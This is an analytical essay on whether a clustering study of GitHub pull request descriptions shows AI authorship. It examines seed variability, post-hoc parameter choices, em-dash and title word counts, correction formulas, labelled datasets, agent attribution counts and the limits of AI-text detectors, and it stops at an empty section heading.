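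The true margin is probably larger, because the descriptions come from only 28 bursts. You can check this by calculating the AI-linked group's share for each of the 28 days. With about 82 descriptions a day, chance alone would give the daily shares a standard deviation of 5.5 points. If the actual standard deviation is 10 points, the margin on the four-week share is 3.7 points instead of 2.0. Taking more pull requests from the same bursts wouldn't narrow the margin much, since there would still be only 28 bursts.

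### Thirty-two runs on the same descriptions

The sorting adds far more uncertainty than the sampling. Abraham ran it 32 times with different random seeds, which set the eight word lists that the program starts from. These seeds are separate from the dates that fix the five-minute windows. Across these runs, the AI-linked group's share in the last four weeks ranged from 36.3% to 63.8%, with a median of 45.5%. With 2,300 descriptions, that range is about 830 to 1,470 in the group.

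The published 45% is near the middle of the runs, so Abraham didn't pick an unusually high one. But the page's summary, as hrbrmstr quotes it, gives the 45% without a range, so readers could assume that rerunning the program would give nearly the same number. A 33rd run would also have a 2 in 33 chance, about 6%, of falling outside the range of the first 32, because each of the 33 is equally likely to be the highest or the lowest.

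The starting lists matter so much because they can decide which of two equally good divisions the program produces. Suppose there are only four descriptions, "plainly button", "plainly query", "fix button" and "fix query", and the program has to make two groups. It can sort them by style, putting the two "plainly" descriptions together, or by subject, putting the two "button" descriptions together. Either way, each description has a KL divergence of 0.35 from its own group's list and a larger one from the other list, so the program stops.

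Real descriptions also have both a style and a subject. One run might keep most AI-linked descriptions of frontend work in the AI-linked group, while another might put many of them in a frontend group with older descriptions. This could change the final share by many percentage points even if the program works correctly.

Researchers usually choose between runs by keeping the one with the smallest total divergence between the descriptions and their lists. Anyone repeating the study should record that total for every seed, along with the group's share at the start and the end. If the runs that end near 36% and 64% fit almost equally well, the data can't show which is better, and the result is a range. If the best runs all end close to one share, that share is a better estimate than the median.

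### What the runs agree on

Each run gives a curve of 84 weekly shares for the AI-linked group. Abraham compared the curves by their correlation, which is 1 when you can turn one curve into the other by stretching it and moving it up or down, and 0 when they have no straight-line relationship. The mean correlation was 0.991.

Curves can be this similar in shape and still end far apart. For example, the share might go from 1% to 5%, 15% and 36% in one run, and from 1% to 8.2%, 26.2% and 64% in another. Each figure in the second run is 1.8 times the one in the first, minus 0.8, so the correlation is exactly 1 even though the final shares differ by 28 percentage points.

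With a correlation of 0.991, most of the runs probably differ by no more than a month or so in when the group started to rise. For comparison, a curve that stays flat through the 52 weeks of 2025 and then rises in a straight line has a correlation of 0.99 with one that starts rising four weeks later, 0.97 with one that starts eight weeks later, and only 0.82 with one that climbs steadily from January 2025. The real curves are less regular, so these figures are only a rough guide.

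The runs differ more in which descriptions they put in the group. Abraham measured this with a score called F1. For two runs, F1 is twice the number of descriptions that both put in the AI-linked group, divided by the sum of the two groups' sizes. The score is 1 if the groups contain exactly the same descriptions and 0 if they have none in common. The mean was 0.770 and the lowest was 0.46.

For example, in a week with 100 descriptions, two runs might each put 45 in the AI-linked group but have only 35 in common. Both runs would give 45%, and F1 would be 70/90, or 0.78. The disagreements cancel out in the weekly share, so the curves can match even when the runs classify many descriptions differently.

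Some of the disagreement comes from the difference in size. If a group with 36.3% of the recent descriptions lay entirely inside one with 63.8%, F1 for those weeks would be 0.73. Size alone could lower F1 to 0.46, the lowest value, only if one group were more than three times as large as the other. In that case, the runs probably differed in which descriptions they put in the group as well as how many.

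The correlation is good evidence that this vocabulary became much more common, and of roughly when it did. The F1 score suggests that the groups are unreliable for labeling individual pull requests. A pull request in the AI-linked group might well have landed in a different group with another seed. A researcher studying whether projects reject AI-linked pull requests more often would have the same problem, and would need to repeat the comparison with several seeds.

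It would be better to label each description by how many of the 32 runs put it in the AI-linked group. The descriptions that all 32 runs put there form a core, which can't exceed 36.3% of descriptions from the last four weeks because that is the size of the smallest group. If the core is 30%, the seed affects only the edges of the group, but if it is 10%, the runs have produced several overlapping groups that it is misleading to treat as one.

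### Settings chosen after seeing the results

Abraham chose both the number of groups and the minimum word frequency after seeing the results. He used eight groups because that ranked "load-bearing" first. When a reader asked why he used eight, he answered that there was "no reason". He may have meant that nothing in the data calls for eight, but readers need to know how he picked the number to judge the ranking.

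This makes the comparison with the Texas sharpshooter more serious, because Abraham adjusted the settings until a particular word came first. Someone who tries enough settings can often find one that gives an answer they like, and the reader sees only that one.

This kind of choice has a limited effect, though. Suppose 5,000 words are frequent enough to qualify, and "load-bearing" has no special connection with the AI-linked group. It would then have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of ranking first at any one setting, and trying eight settings would raise that only to about 1 in 625. Changing the number of groups could easily move a word from third place to first but is unlikely to bring one up from the middle of the list, so "load-bearing" must have been near the top already.

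The minimum frequency of 45 uses probably helped "load-bearing" rank first. Rarer words with no uses outside the group are easy to find, and a lower minimum would probably have put some of them first. A word that just met the minimum, with 44 uses inside the group and 1 outside, would score about 165, well above the 120 of "load-bearing". Since "load-bearing" ranked first, the published ranking can't contain such a word. A minimum above 101, the number of times "load-bearing" occurs, would have removed it from the list.

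The number of groups matters more for the 45%. With only three or four groups, the program would probably combine the AI-linked descriptions with other English prose, which would raise the share. With thirty, it might separate AI-linked descriptions about databases from those about web pages, so no single group would be as large. The 45% is the share at one level of detail, which Abraham chose for the sake of the ranking.

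The 32 runs partly answer the objection, because Abraham did not choose their seeds for putting "load-bearing" first. If the rise had depended on one particular seed, the weekly curves would not have matched so closely. But changing the seed changes only the starting lists, so these runs can't show what would happen with five groups or twelve.

The enlarged version is better evidence on that point. It used ten groups instead of eight, and its AI-linked group still ended above 40%, so the rise is unlikely to depend on having exactly eight groups. But ten is only one other value, and Abraham already knew the first result when he made the change.

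A more thorough check would be to run the analysis with every number of groups from 4 to 20, using several minimum frequencies and several seeds, and publish all the final shares. Another would be to sort pull requests from later months using the eight word lists as they were on August 17, 2026, because Abraham couldn't have adjusted his settings to suit descriptions that hadn't been written yet.

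### Counting em dashes

A count of a single text feature doesn't depend on the seeds or the number of groups. Abraham found that em dashes, the long dashes that set off part of a sentence, rose from 0.2 to 132.4 per 10,000 words.

At the starting rate, an em dash appeared once in 50,000 words, or roughly once in a week of Abraham's sample. At the final rate, it appeared once in every 76 words, so a description of average length has more than one. Most keyboards have no em dash key, so it isn't surprising that programmers typing into a text box hardly used it.

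The increase is certainly large, but the estimate of about 660-fold is very uncertain because the starting rate is so low. A rate that rounds to 0.2 could be between 0.15 and 0.25, which would put the increase between about 530-fold and 880-fold. A single early description full of dashes could also change the estimate noticeably.

Em dashes are also evidence that the 1.0% of descriptions in the AI-linked group at the start of 2025 were written differently from the group's recent ones. If the group contains all the recent em dashes and about two thirds of the recent words, as the word counts suggest, its recent rate is about 200 em dashes per 10,000 words. At that rate, the early descriptions alone would have given the whole sample about 5 em dashes per 10,000 words, 25 times what Abraham found.

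So most of those early descriptions were probably a different kind of writing, and the rise in the later style may have started from well below 1.0%.

The rate per 10,000 words doesn't show how many descriptions changed. An average of 1.4 em dashes per description could mean that nearly all of them have one or two, or that one in seven has ten. Counting the share of descriptions with at least one em dash each week, and comparing it with the AI-linked group's share of all descriptions, would be more useful. If em dashes were also much more common inside the group than outside it, that would support the grouping, which is based on words.

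Even the share of descriptions with em dashes would depend on which AI models people use. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study by the marketing firm Graphite, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses em dashes 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT. If many programmers switched to Astra from a model that uses a lot of dashes, the share would fall even if AI still wrote just as many descriptions.

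"Load-bearing" has the same weakness. Jadhav reports one user's count of 0.5 uses per 10,000 words in Claude Opus 4.6's output and 12.0 in Opus 4.7's. If that count is roughly right, the word would have become much more common when people switched to Opus 4.7, even if they used Claude no more than before.

A model can also lose its best-known habits without coming closer to human writing overall. Druck found that Astra uses familiar signs of AI writing 29% less often than human writers do, but makes statements about what things are not at 12 times the human rate. In October 2026, an update to Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026) reported that GPT's word choice was moving further from that of human writers while Claude's was moving closer. A count of em dashes would miss the change in GPT. Abraham's grouping is more likely to catch it because it compares a large vocabulary instead of one or two well-known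 signs.

### Counting words in titles

Wayne also counted words, but he used all the public pull requests that GitHub's search could find. He had noticed "spine" turning up in AI-written specifications, which are precise descriptions of what a program should do, and wondered whether the word was spreading. He searched pull request titles for it, then for other words that he or people he knew had noticed.

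He compared the first eight months of 2026, which he describes as nine, with the whole of 2025. The number of public pull requests grew by a factor of about 1.5 between those periods, so the table's last column shows each word's growth divided by 1.5. This also corrects for the shorter period in 2026, because it affects the word counts and the totals equally.

| Word in title | Growth from 2025 to 2026 | Growth relative to all public pull requests |
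|---|---|---|
| lane | 30 times | 20 times |
| spine | 20 times | 13 times |
| seam | 20 times | 13 times |
| truth | 15 times | 10 times |
| ladder | 10 times | 7 times |
| proof | 8 times | 5 times |

Sampling error can't explain these increases, because Wayne didn't take a sample. GitHub's growth can't explain them either, unless his totals are wrong by a factor of five or more. The timing also fits Abraham's curves fairly well. The count for "spine" grew by about half each month from January to April 2026 and then doubled in both May and June, so June's count was more than 13 times January's.

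The words are still rare. "Spine" appeared in just over 17,000 titles in 2026, or about one in every 6,500. Only about three of Abraham's roughly 18,000 descriptions from that year would have such a title, too few to show a trend. Wayne's method can detect changes that don't show up in Abraham's sample, but it can't confirm that 45% of descriptions changed, because the same increase in "spine" could come from a few people using the word constantly or from many people using it once.

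Raw counts can mislead badly. In 2022, automatic boto3 upgrades put "ladder" into more pull request descriptions than there were titles containing "spine" in all of 2026. Someone who saw only the yearly totals might have thought that programmers had suddenly started choosing the word more often. The spike disappears in titles, but "ladder" still grew tenfold there between 2025 and 2026.

Titles can have the same problem on a smaller scale. Wayne joked that one person might have submitted 15,000 changes to a chiropractor's repository, and said he would ignore that possibility. That many changes would account for most of the "spine" titles. Wayne did look at some of these titles and found that many listed Claude or Cursor, another AI coding tool, as a co-author. Counting the accounts behind each word would show whether only a few were responsible for most of its uses. A similar check, Abraham's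 requirement of at least 20 accounts, kept "pullrequest" out of the first version.

Words can also become more common because people are working on different things. Wayne pointed out that interest in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check programs, could explain some of the growth in "proof". He also wondered whether "lane" referred to part of a processor. "Spine" and "seam" are harder to explain this way, since neither belongs to a subject that suddenly became popular in 2026.

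Wayne's figures for "gate" are inconsistent and need a recount before anyone uses them. He counted 700,000 titles in 2026 and described that as one in 300 pull requests, but 700,000 out of 110 million is about one in 157.

Wayne's list is also open to the sharpshooter objection, because he tested words that people had already noticed becoming more common. He tried one word, "lamp", as a joke and found nothing unusual. A proper comparison would match each word with several others that were about equally common in 2025, chosen without looking at how their use changed afterwards.

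The same search could test Abraham's ranking. "Plainly", "quietly" and "survived" ranked near the top in his sample of fewer than 50,000 descriptions. If they grew much faster than their comparison words across all public pull requests, the ranking would reflect a change on GitHub as a whole. If they didn't, they might be peculiar to his sample, or agents might use them in descriptions but seldom in titles. Repeating the search on descriptions, with the automated upgrades removed, would help show which explanation is right.

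## Estimating how many descriptions AI wrote

The Hacker News reader had good reasons to conclude that Claude had written about 40% of supposedly human-authored pull requests. The AI-linked group's top word was already notorious as Claude's, and the group grew from almost nothing to nearly half of the sample while coding agents were spreading across GitHub. It is hard to think of another change in programmers' habits that would be so large and quick.

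Abraham wrote that he was "NOT tracking Claude tics", and he was right that doing so would take labelled data. People who write full English prose may have written some of the descriptions in the group, and some AI descriptions may be in other groups. To estimate AI's share from the group's share, you need to know how common each error is.

### Converting the group's share into AI's share

Suppose AI wrote 500 of 1,000 recent descriptions. If 80% of the AI descriptions and 10% of the human ones are in the AI-linked group, the group contains 400 AI descriptions and 50 human ones, or 45% of the 1,000.

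In general, let a be the fraction of descriptions that AI wrote, t the fraction of AI descriptions that land in the group, and f the fraction of human descriptions that do. The group's share, s, is then

s = at + (1 − a)f

Moving f to the left gives s − f = a(t − f), so

a = (s − f)/(t − f)

Nobody has measured t or f for Abraham's groups. This table uses assumed values to show how much t and f affect the estimate when s is 45%.

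| Assumed t | Assumed f | AI's share of all descriptions | AI's share inside the group | AI's share outside the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 56% | 99% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 0.01 | 75% | 99% | 54% |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 50% | 89% | 18% |

AI's share is above 45% in every row because more AI descriptions fall outside the group than human descriptions fall inside it. In the second row, AI also wrote more than half of the descriptions outside the group. So if t is low, a description's absence from the group is poor evidence that a person wrote it.

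If f is 0.01, AI wrote at least 44% of the descriptions, because t can't be more than 1. The estimate rises as t falls, and reaches 100% when t is 0.45.

The AI share can be much lower than 44% only if f is large. There is some evidence that f was small at the start of 2025, when the group contained only 1.0% of all descriptions. Even if AI wrote a tenth of the descriptions then and none of them landed in the group, f was only about 1.1%, and that figure includes everyone who already wrote full English sentences.

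An f of 0.10 in 2026 would therefore mean that human descriptions had become about nine times as likely to fall in the group. That could happen if programmers picked up AI wording, or if the people who joined GitHub in 2026 wrote differently from those already there. But AI's share could be as low as 20% only if f were at least 0.31. Nearly a third of human descriptions would then have to be written in a style that at most one in ninety had eighteen months earlier, which seems very unlikely.

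The group's share depends on the random seed, and t and f probably do too, so all three should come from the same run. Comparing runs also checks the method. If t and f are accurate for each run, one that puts 36% of descriptions in the group should give about the same estimate of AI's share as one that puts 64% there.

Claude's share is harder to estimate because the group can also include other agents' descriptions. If the group includes 90% of Claude's descriptions, 60% of other models' and 1% of people's, it would make up about 45% of the total whether Claude wrote 40% of all descriptions and other models 14%, or Claude wrote 20% and other models 44%. The reader's figure of 40% for Claude is possible, but the chart can't distinguish it from 20%.

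### Finding descriptions with a known author

The easiest way to measure t is to use labels that Abraham's sample probably already contains. Claude Code can end a description with the line "Generated with Claude Code". You could collect the recent descriptions that have this line, delete it, and compare each description with the eight word lists from the published run. The fraction of these descriptions that are closest to the AI-linked list is an estimate of t for Claude. If the line were left in, the program would count words such as "generated" and "Claude", which unmarked AI descriptions may not have.

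400 marked descriptions would be enough to estimate a t near 0.8 to within about four percentage points. If f is 0.01, AI's share would then be between 53% and 59%.

A bigger problem is that marked descriptions may not be typical of AI-written ones. Someone who turns the line off may also rewrite what Claude produces, or tell it to keep descriptions short and plain. A smaller share of those descriptions would then be in the group, so t measured from marked descriptions would be too high and the estimate of AI's share too low.

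Co-author lines in commits identify more pull requests, but they are weaker evidence that AI wrote the description. The line means that an agent worked on the code, though the programmer may still have written the description. A study that used these lines as labels would probably include some human writing in its AI examples.

Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026) have already published a much larger set of labelled pull requests, *AIDev*, which contains 932,791 from five coding agents, with their descriptions. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), the labels come from the agents' bot accounts, tags that the agents' platforms add to pull requests, and information in the commits. Copilot and Devin use their own accounts, which Abraham's filters should remove. But Codex, Cursor and Claude Code post from the account of the developer who launched them (*For Coding Agents, the Repository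 Matters*, 2026), so AIDev has many examples of the agent writing that Abraham's filters let through.

AIDev can't provide the t for August 2026 because it stops on August 1, 2025, months before "load-bearing" became a common complaint. Many of its Claude Code descriptions from July 2025 have emoji in their headings and describe improvements as "comprehensive". Few of them would probably fall into a group whose top words include "plainly" and "quietly".

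If most of AIDev's descriptions fall outside the AI-linked group, AI was already writing descriptions in 2025 that Abraham's chart doesn't count as AI-linked. Some of the rise from 1.0% to 45% would then come from AI models changing their style, and the share of descriptions written by AI would have grown more slowly than the AI-linked group.

The mix of agents in AIDev is also out of date. Its curated part has 33,596 pull requests from better-known projects, of which 21,799 came from Codex and only 459 from Claude Code. If 90% of Claude's descriptions and 50% of every other agent's fall in the group, then with AIDev's mix, t would be about 0.51 and AI's share of descriptions would be 89%. At the same rates, if Claude instead wrote 63% of the AI descriptions, t would be 0.75 and AI's share would be 59%. Anyone measuring t should do so separately for each agent, then weight the results by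 how much each agent was used in the last four weeks.

Some people say they used AI, but searching for these statements brings up a lot of irrelevant text. Tufano, Pepe and colleagues (2026), in *Developers and Generative AI*, searched GitHub's commits, pull requests and issues (bug reports and requests) for "ChatGPT" and "Copilot" and got almost 1.2 million results. Many came from projects that were building features on top of these products. Even after filtering the results by the surrounding words, the researchers had to read 728 mentions of ChatGPT to find 343 real cases of use, and 933 mentions of Copilot to find 281.

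Tufano and colleagues also warn that their cases come from developers willing to disclose AI help. A programmer who writes "I used ChatGPT for the tests" may also edit the description carefully. The collection includes 21,933 pull requests that suit this estimate better, because a standard line shows that Copilot generated the description. These date from January 2025 or earlier, so their style is also old.

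Measuring f is harder because people don't label their descriptions as human-written. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compares AIDev's agents with 6,618 human pull requests from the first half of 2025, but people could have pasted some of those descriptions from a chatbot, which would leave no agent's mark. Descriptions from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 are safer to use because almost all of them should be human-written. They would show how often people's older writing lands in the group, but not whether people's writing has changed since.

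To estimate a current f, a researcher could ask people who submitted several hundred randomly chosen descriptions how they wrote them. Those who used AI might be less likely to reply or to admit it. That matters less here than in a survey of AI use, because estimating f requires a reliable set of human descriptions but not a count of how many there are. Even a few AI descriptions in that set would still raise the estimate. If 5% of the set were AI-written and t was 0.8, they would add about four percentage points to f.

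The best data would be pairs of descriptions for the same change. You could take a few thousand pull requests from 2021 and 2022 and have current versions of Claude Code, Codex and Cursor each describe the code changes. You could then estimate f for older writing from the human originals, and t for each agent from the new descriptions. Both sets would cover the same subjects, so you wouldn't mistake a group about databases or web design for an AI group. The new descriptions might still differ from real AI descriptions, since an agent that has spent an hour fixing a fault has more to report than one that sees only the finished code.

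### Counting pull requests that carry an agent's mark

Direct counts of agent-made pull requests give another check on the 45%. The podcast AI & I said agents created 17 million pull requests in March 2026, in its introduction to an interview with GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle. Claw Times (2026) credits the same figure to the news site The Information, which it cites through another outlet, and gives about 4 million for September 2025.

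Wayne found only about 14 million public pull requests a month in 2026, so the 17 million made by agents must include some in private repositories. That 17 million is about 19% of the 90 million pull requests that projects merged each month that spring, according to the GitHub figure that basilsworkshop discussed. Agents' share of all new pull requests would be lower, because the 90 million excludes those that projects never merged. But an agent working through a programmer's login is easy to miss, so the true number of agent-made pull requests is probably higher than 17 million.

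Amplifying's *Coding Agents* index (2026) gives more regular counts of public GitHub pull requests that carry a visible sign of an agent. In early June 2026, 17.4% of the 7,998 most recent pull requests had one. Claude Code alone accounted for 13.2%, and bots that upgrade libraries opened another 13.8%.

The data closest in time to the last four weeks Abraham studied is from August 28, when Amplifying (2026) found signs of an agent on 21% of 600 recent pull requests. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026) reports a share of 32.5% in a sample through September 27. The share was 21% again in Amplifying's sample through October 31, and 17.8% of 1,990 pull requests in its newest figure, from December 1.

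These figures don't show that agents' work rose and then fell, because the August sample is a single burst, like one of Abraham's. At the rate Wayne counted, 600 pull requests arrive in about two minutes. The result also depends on which projects are sampled. Amplifying's *Languages* gives 30.1% across 32 programming languages, with 42.6% for Swift, which programmers use for iPhone apps, and 16.3% for Vue, a tool for building web pages.

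Amplifying counted 514,000 pull requests a week from Claude Code in late August and 1.6 million by late October. If Claude's output tripled while agents' share stayed near 21%, either the total number of public pull requests grew about as fast or the measurement changed. Amplifying warns that large counts based on declared attribution can swing by 30 to 40% between runs. Amplifying's *Methodology* states that the exact search queries are private, so outsiders can't easily check the counts.

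The August figure is comparable with Abraham's only after removing the accounts he removed. In late August, about 5% of the marked pull requests came from Copilot, Jules (Google's coding agent) or Devin, which are visible through their own bots or workflows. If library bots still opened about 14% of all public pull requests, roughly 23% of those attributed to humans carried an agent's mark.

That is about half of the AI-linked group's 45%. Both figures can be right if many AI-written descriptions are unmarked, which is plausible because users can turn the marks off and Gemini's command-line agent leaves nothing public to detect. The index also misses Codex when it runs on a programmer's own computer rather than in OpenAI's cloud. If AI wrote 56% of the descriptions, about four in ten of the AI-written ones carried a mark, and if it wrote 75%, about three in ten did.

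Marks also affect which agent seems to be ahead. Codex was far ahead in an earlier count by the programmer Simon Willison, but he said Claude Code would be "dramatically under-counted" because his method covered only agents whose pull requests are easy to identify. Claude Code leads the newer index, which also counts pull requests that carry Claude's own attribution. Neither ranking shows what share of the AI-linked group Claude wrote.

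### Estimating AI's share without the groups

Researchers who study scientific papers had the same problem a few years earlier and found ways to estimate AI's share without deciding who wrote each text. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak and colleagues (2025) looked for words that had suddenly become more common in abstracts on PubMed, a database of medical research. For each word, they used the years before ChatGPT to project how many abstracts would have contained it in 2024, then subtracted this from the actual number. They estimated that AI had helped write at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts.

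The conversion formula shows why the result is a minimum. Let a be the share of texts that AI wrote, s the share of all texts that contain a marker word, t the share of AI texts that do, and f the share of human texts that do. The excess, s − f, equals a(t − f). Since t − f can't be more than 1, the excess can't be more than a. For example, if AI wrote half of all abstracts and used the word in a fifth of those, while humans almost never used it, the excess would be about a tenth.

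Counting a single word would give a very low minimum for the share of pull request descriptions that AI wrote. Even if all 98 uses of "load-bearing" in the AI-linked group came from different descriptions in the last four weeks, those would be only about 4% of that period's descriptions. The usual solution is to choose a set of marker words and count the descriptions that contain at least one. To avoid the sharpshooter problem, you would choose the words using half of the descriptions and do the count on the other half.

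Differences in length distort this estimate more than they would for abstracts, which journals usually keep to similar lengths. A word that occurs once per 1,000 words will appear in about 6% of 65-word descriptions but in 21% of 240-word ones. If descriptions grew from 65 to 240 words, the method would produce an excess of 15 percentage points even if word choice hadn't changed. Counting only the first 50 words of each description, and leaving out shorter ones, would mostly fix this.

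The method also needs a baseline from before AI writing was common. Abraham's data starts in January 2025, and Tufano and colleagues found that Copilot had already written thousands of descriptions by then. A repeat of the study should take its baseline from 2021 and 2022.

In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang and colleagues (2024) used a different method to study reviews of papers submitted to AI conferences. They measured word frequencies in reviews written by people and in reviews they had asked an AI model to write, then found the mixture of the two that best matched the new reviews. They estimated that AI had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text.

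For one word, the calculation is the same as before. Suppose "plainly" appears in 2% of human descriptions, 30% of AI descriptions and 17% of recent ones. Then AI wrote (17 − 2)/(30 − 2), or about 54%, of the recent ones. Other words might give 60% or 48%. The full method uses all the words together. Let a be the share of recent descriptions that AI wrote. If a description's words have probability P in human writing and Q in AI writing, their probability in a recent description is (1 − a)P + aQ. The program tries different values of a and keeps the one that makes all the recent descriptions together most probable.

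This would suit Abraham's data well. It doesn't require a random seed or a chosen number of groups, and a description that either a human or an AI could have written doesn't have to be counted entirely as one or the other. P and Q could also come directly from the paired descriptions.

The weakness is that the AI examples have to match the AI people were using. If "plainly" appeared in only 20% of the AI examples because they came from an older model, the same 17% would give an AI share of 83% instead of 54%. Because AI vocabulary changes from one model to the next, you would need new examples for each major release and some idea of how quickly programmers switched. You would also need an up-to-date P, or wording that people had picked up from AI would count as AI writing.

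### Why no single description can be classified

Estimates of how many descriptions AI wrote in a large collection can be fairly accurate, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel or because a researcher can measure the errors and correct for them. Neither applies when judging a single description, which is also often too short to contain much evidence. The median description in Abraham's sample has 65 words.

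With a lead of 0.05 per word, a description of average length is about 190 times as probable under one word list as under another, but a 65-word description is only about 26 times as probable, and a 20-word one 2.7 times. These ratios compare word lists rather than authors. If 10% of human-written descriptions are classed as AI-linked (f = 0.10) and 80% of AI-written ones are (t = 0.8), people wrote about 110 of the roughly 1,000 AI-linked descriptions from the last four weeks.

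*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues, 2026) tested how well purpose-built AI detectors work outside the collections they were trained on. The researchers measured 38 features of each text, such as its number of paragraphs and the variety of its words, and kept the most useful 30. They then trained four standard kinds of classifier on two public collections, PAN CLEF (essays, news and fiction) and COLING (shorter and more varied texts).

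The researchers scored the detectors with F1, which measures how closely the texts a detector flags match the texts AI wrote. A perfect score is 100. The best detector trained on the PAN CLEF collection scored 97.3 on other texts from that collection. All four PAN CLEF detectors scored lower on the COLING collection, and one fell from 96.9 to 67.2. The researchers also tested the best detector from each collection on text from AI models that were not in either detector's training data.

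| Model that wrote the texts | Number of texts | Missed by the PAN CLEF detector | Missed by the COLING detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 761 | 23.3% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1,049 | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 228 | 0.4% | 18.4% |

The detector that was better at recognising text from GPT-5.2 was much worse at recognising text from Gemini 3 Pro. A project that used one of these detectors could conclude that its contributors had stopped using AI when they had only switched models.

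False positives were a bigger problem. Pudasaini and colleagues examined 10,000 texts from COLING using a detector with an F1 score of about 80. It caught 6,141 of the 6,280 AI texts (almost 98%) but also flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 human texts (74%). The F1 score can be high despite these errors because it doesn't count the human texts that the detector correctly leaves alone.

The detector relied most on the number of paragraphs. The median was one paragraph for the AI texts it identified correctly and 17 for the human texts. In pull requests, this pattern could easily be reversed, since a person in a hurry often writes one paragraph and an agent may write several sections with headings. Many of the errors were in short texts. The most common length was 34 words for human texts flagged as AI and 14 for AI texts the detector missed. The researchers recommend a minimum length, and many pull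 request descriptions would probably be too short to meet it.

Combining detectors helps. When Pudasaini and colleagues combined their four PAN CLEF classifiers and tested them on a third collection, the average F1 was 94.6, compared with 64.0 for the best single classifier. But those texts averaged about 500 words, and the AI-written ones came from older models, so the result is weak evidence of how well the combination would work on a 65-word note about a database fix.

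Detectors have also given odd results on software projects. In *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran several detectors on code and comments from eight projects, covering 2021 to 2025. The share of code that looked AI-generated fell over those years, while the share of comments stayed about the same. Programmers are unlikely to have used less AI in 2025 than in 2021, so the detectors were probably reacting to something else. Ji and colleagues had no labelled data from these projects to check the results against, and they note that the best cutoff for calling a text AI-generated varies with the kind of writing.

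In principle, even a poor detector can help estimate a total, because the conversion formula works for detectors as well as for vocabulary groups. Suppose the COLING detector flagged 85% of recent descriptions. With its t of 0.98 and f of 0.74, AI's share would be about 46%. But if the detector flagged only 64% of human pull request descriptions, AI's share would be about 62%. A detector would therefore need the same labelled descriptions as Abraham's groups, and its estimate would be more sensitive to errors in them.

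## Where the words come from

Programmers used "load-bearing" and "seam" long before AI wrote pull requests. A load-bearing wall holds up part of a building, and programmers borrowed the term for code that looks removable but that something else depends on. Some of Abraham's readers knew the term from operations work (keeping servers and networks running), where a "load-bearing bug" is a fault that other software relies on. Another knew it from LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI.

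"Seam" has a clearer origin in Michael Feathers's 2004 book *Working Effectively with Legacy Code*, where it means a place where you can change what a program does without editing the code there. If a calendar program calls a separate function to get today's date, that call is a seam, because a test can swap in a function that always returns February 29. Readers have noticed that Claude uses the word more loosely, for almost any boundary between two parts of a program.

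"Load-bearing" is an old term, but its frequent use in pull requests is new. It occurs only three times in the nearly four million words outside the AI-linked group, so the programmers who knew the term hardly ever typed it in a pull request. One reader compared agents to technical coworkers, who all have a few pet phrases, but millions of people now work with the same agent.

### Whether the vocabulary is Claude's

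The evidence that these words come from Claude is mainly users' complaints, one user's count that Jadhav reports, and the many pull requests with "spine" in the title that listed Claude as a co-author when Wayne checked.

The user's count doesn't fit Abraham's data very well. In that count, Opus 4.7 used "load-bearing" 12.0 times per 10,000 words, or 1,200 times per million, while the AI-linked group has 93 uses per million. Even if Opus 4.7 had written only the group's descriptions from the last four weeks, at about 240 words each, the word should have occurred about 290 times in them. It occurs 98 times in the whole group over all 84 weeks. Claude may use the word less in pull requests than in conversation, the user's count may have been unusual, or Claude may have written fewer of the group's descriptions than people assume.

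Users have also seen these words from other agents, including Cursor and Codex. Cursor is weak evidence that the words aren't unique to Claude, because it lets people choose models from several companies, including Anthropic, so a pull request that lists Cursor may contain Claude's writing. Codex is better evidence because it runs OpenAI's models. But the reports about Codex are a few people's impressions, and one reader had never seen it write anything as strange as Claude's worst sentences.

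Abraham's failed attempt to identify the source of the words from model release dates is weak evidence against Claude, because models are often released too close together to separate their effects. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on September 3. A jump in that week's share could come from either model. Programmers also take weeks to switch models, so even a large change in vocabulary would appear as a gradual climb.

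Studies of other kinds of writing show that a model family can have its own vocabulary, even among ordinary words. In the poems that *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examined, Google's Gemma was the only family that used "initially", "remarkably" or "relatively". *Antislop* (2025) compared models by the 120 words and 80 short phrases that each overused most relative to human writers. It warns that these lists depend on the kind of writing, so a list from fiction is of little use for studying pull requests.

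The words also change from one generation of models to the next. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) found this when it checked its marker words against 1,437 abstracts written by three companies' models. Any description of "Claude's vocabulary" therefore needs to specify the model version.

In the closest test on pull requests, *AgenTag*, Ghaleb (2026) trained a program to tell the five agents in AIDev apart after deleting signatures, links to the agents' websites and the agents' names. With common and rare agents weighted as equally as the data allowed, the program's F1 score was 0.83 using only titles and descriptions, 0.89 with commit messages added, and 0.59 using only the code. The agents differed much more in how they described their changes than in the changes themselves.

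Claude Code was the hardest of the five agents to recognise, partly because AIDev has only 458 usable pull requests from it. In AIDev's natural mix of agents, the program's F1 score for Claude Code was 0.45 from text alone and 0.72 when Ghaleb put the signatures back. The result still suggests that Claude's descriptions had no very obvious style in July 2025, when the data ends. If programmers can now recognise them easily, the style has probably changed since.

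Descriptions of each agent's style also need care. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) reported that long, multi-line commit messages distinguished Codex, while Ghaleb found that Codex wrote unusually short ones. A program can rely heavily on message length in either case, and an importance score alone doesn't show whether the messages were long or short. Signatures can also distort these descriptions, since 84% of Devin's commit messages had several lines when signatures were included, but only 28% did after they were removed.

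Claude is the most likely main source of these words for now, but nobody has measured its share, and Wu and colleagues found few comparable measurements for the newest models. A researcher could settle much of this by counting "load-bearing", "plainly" and the other top words in signed pull requests from August 2026, separately for each model version.

### Claude Code's built-in instructions

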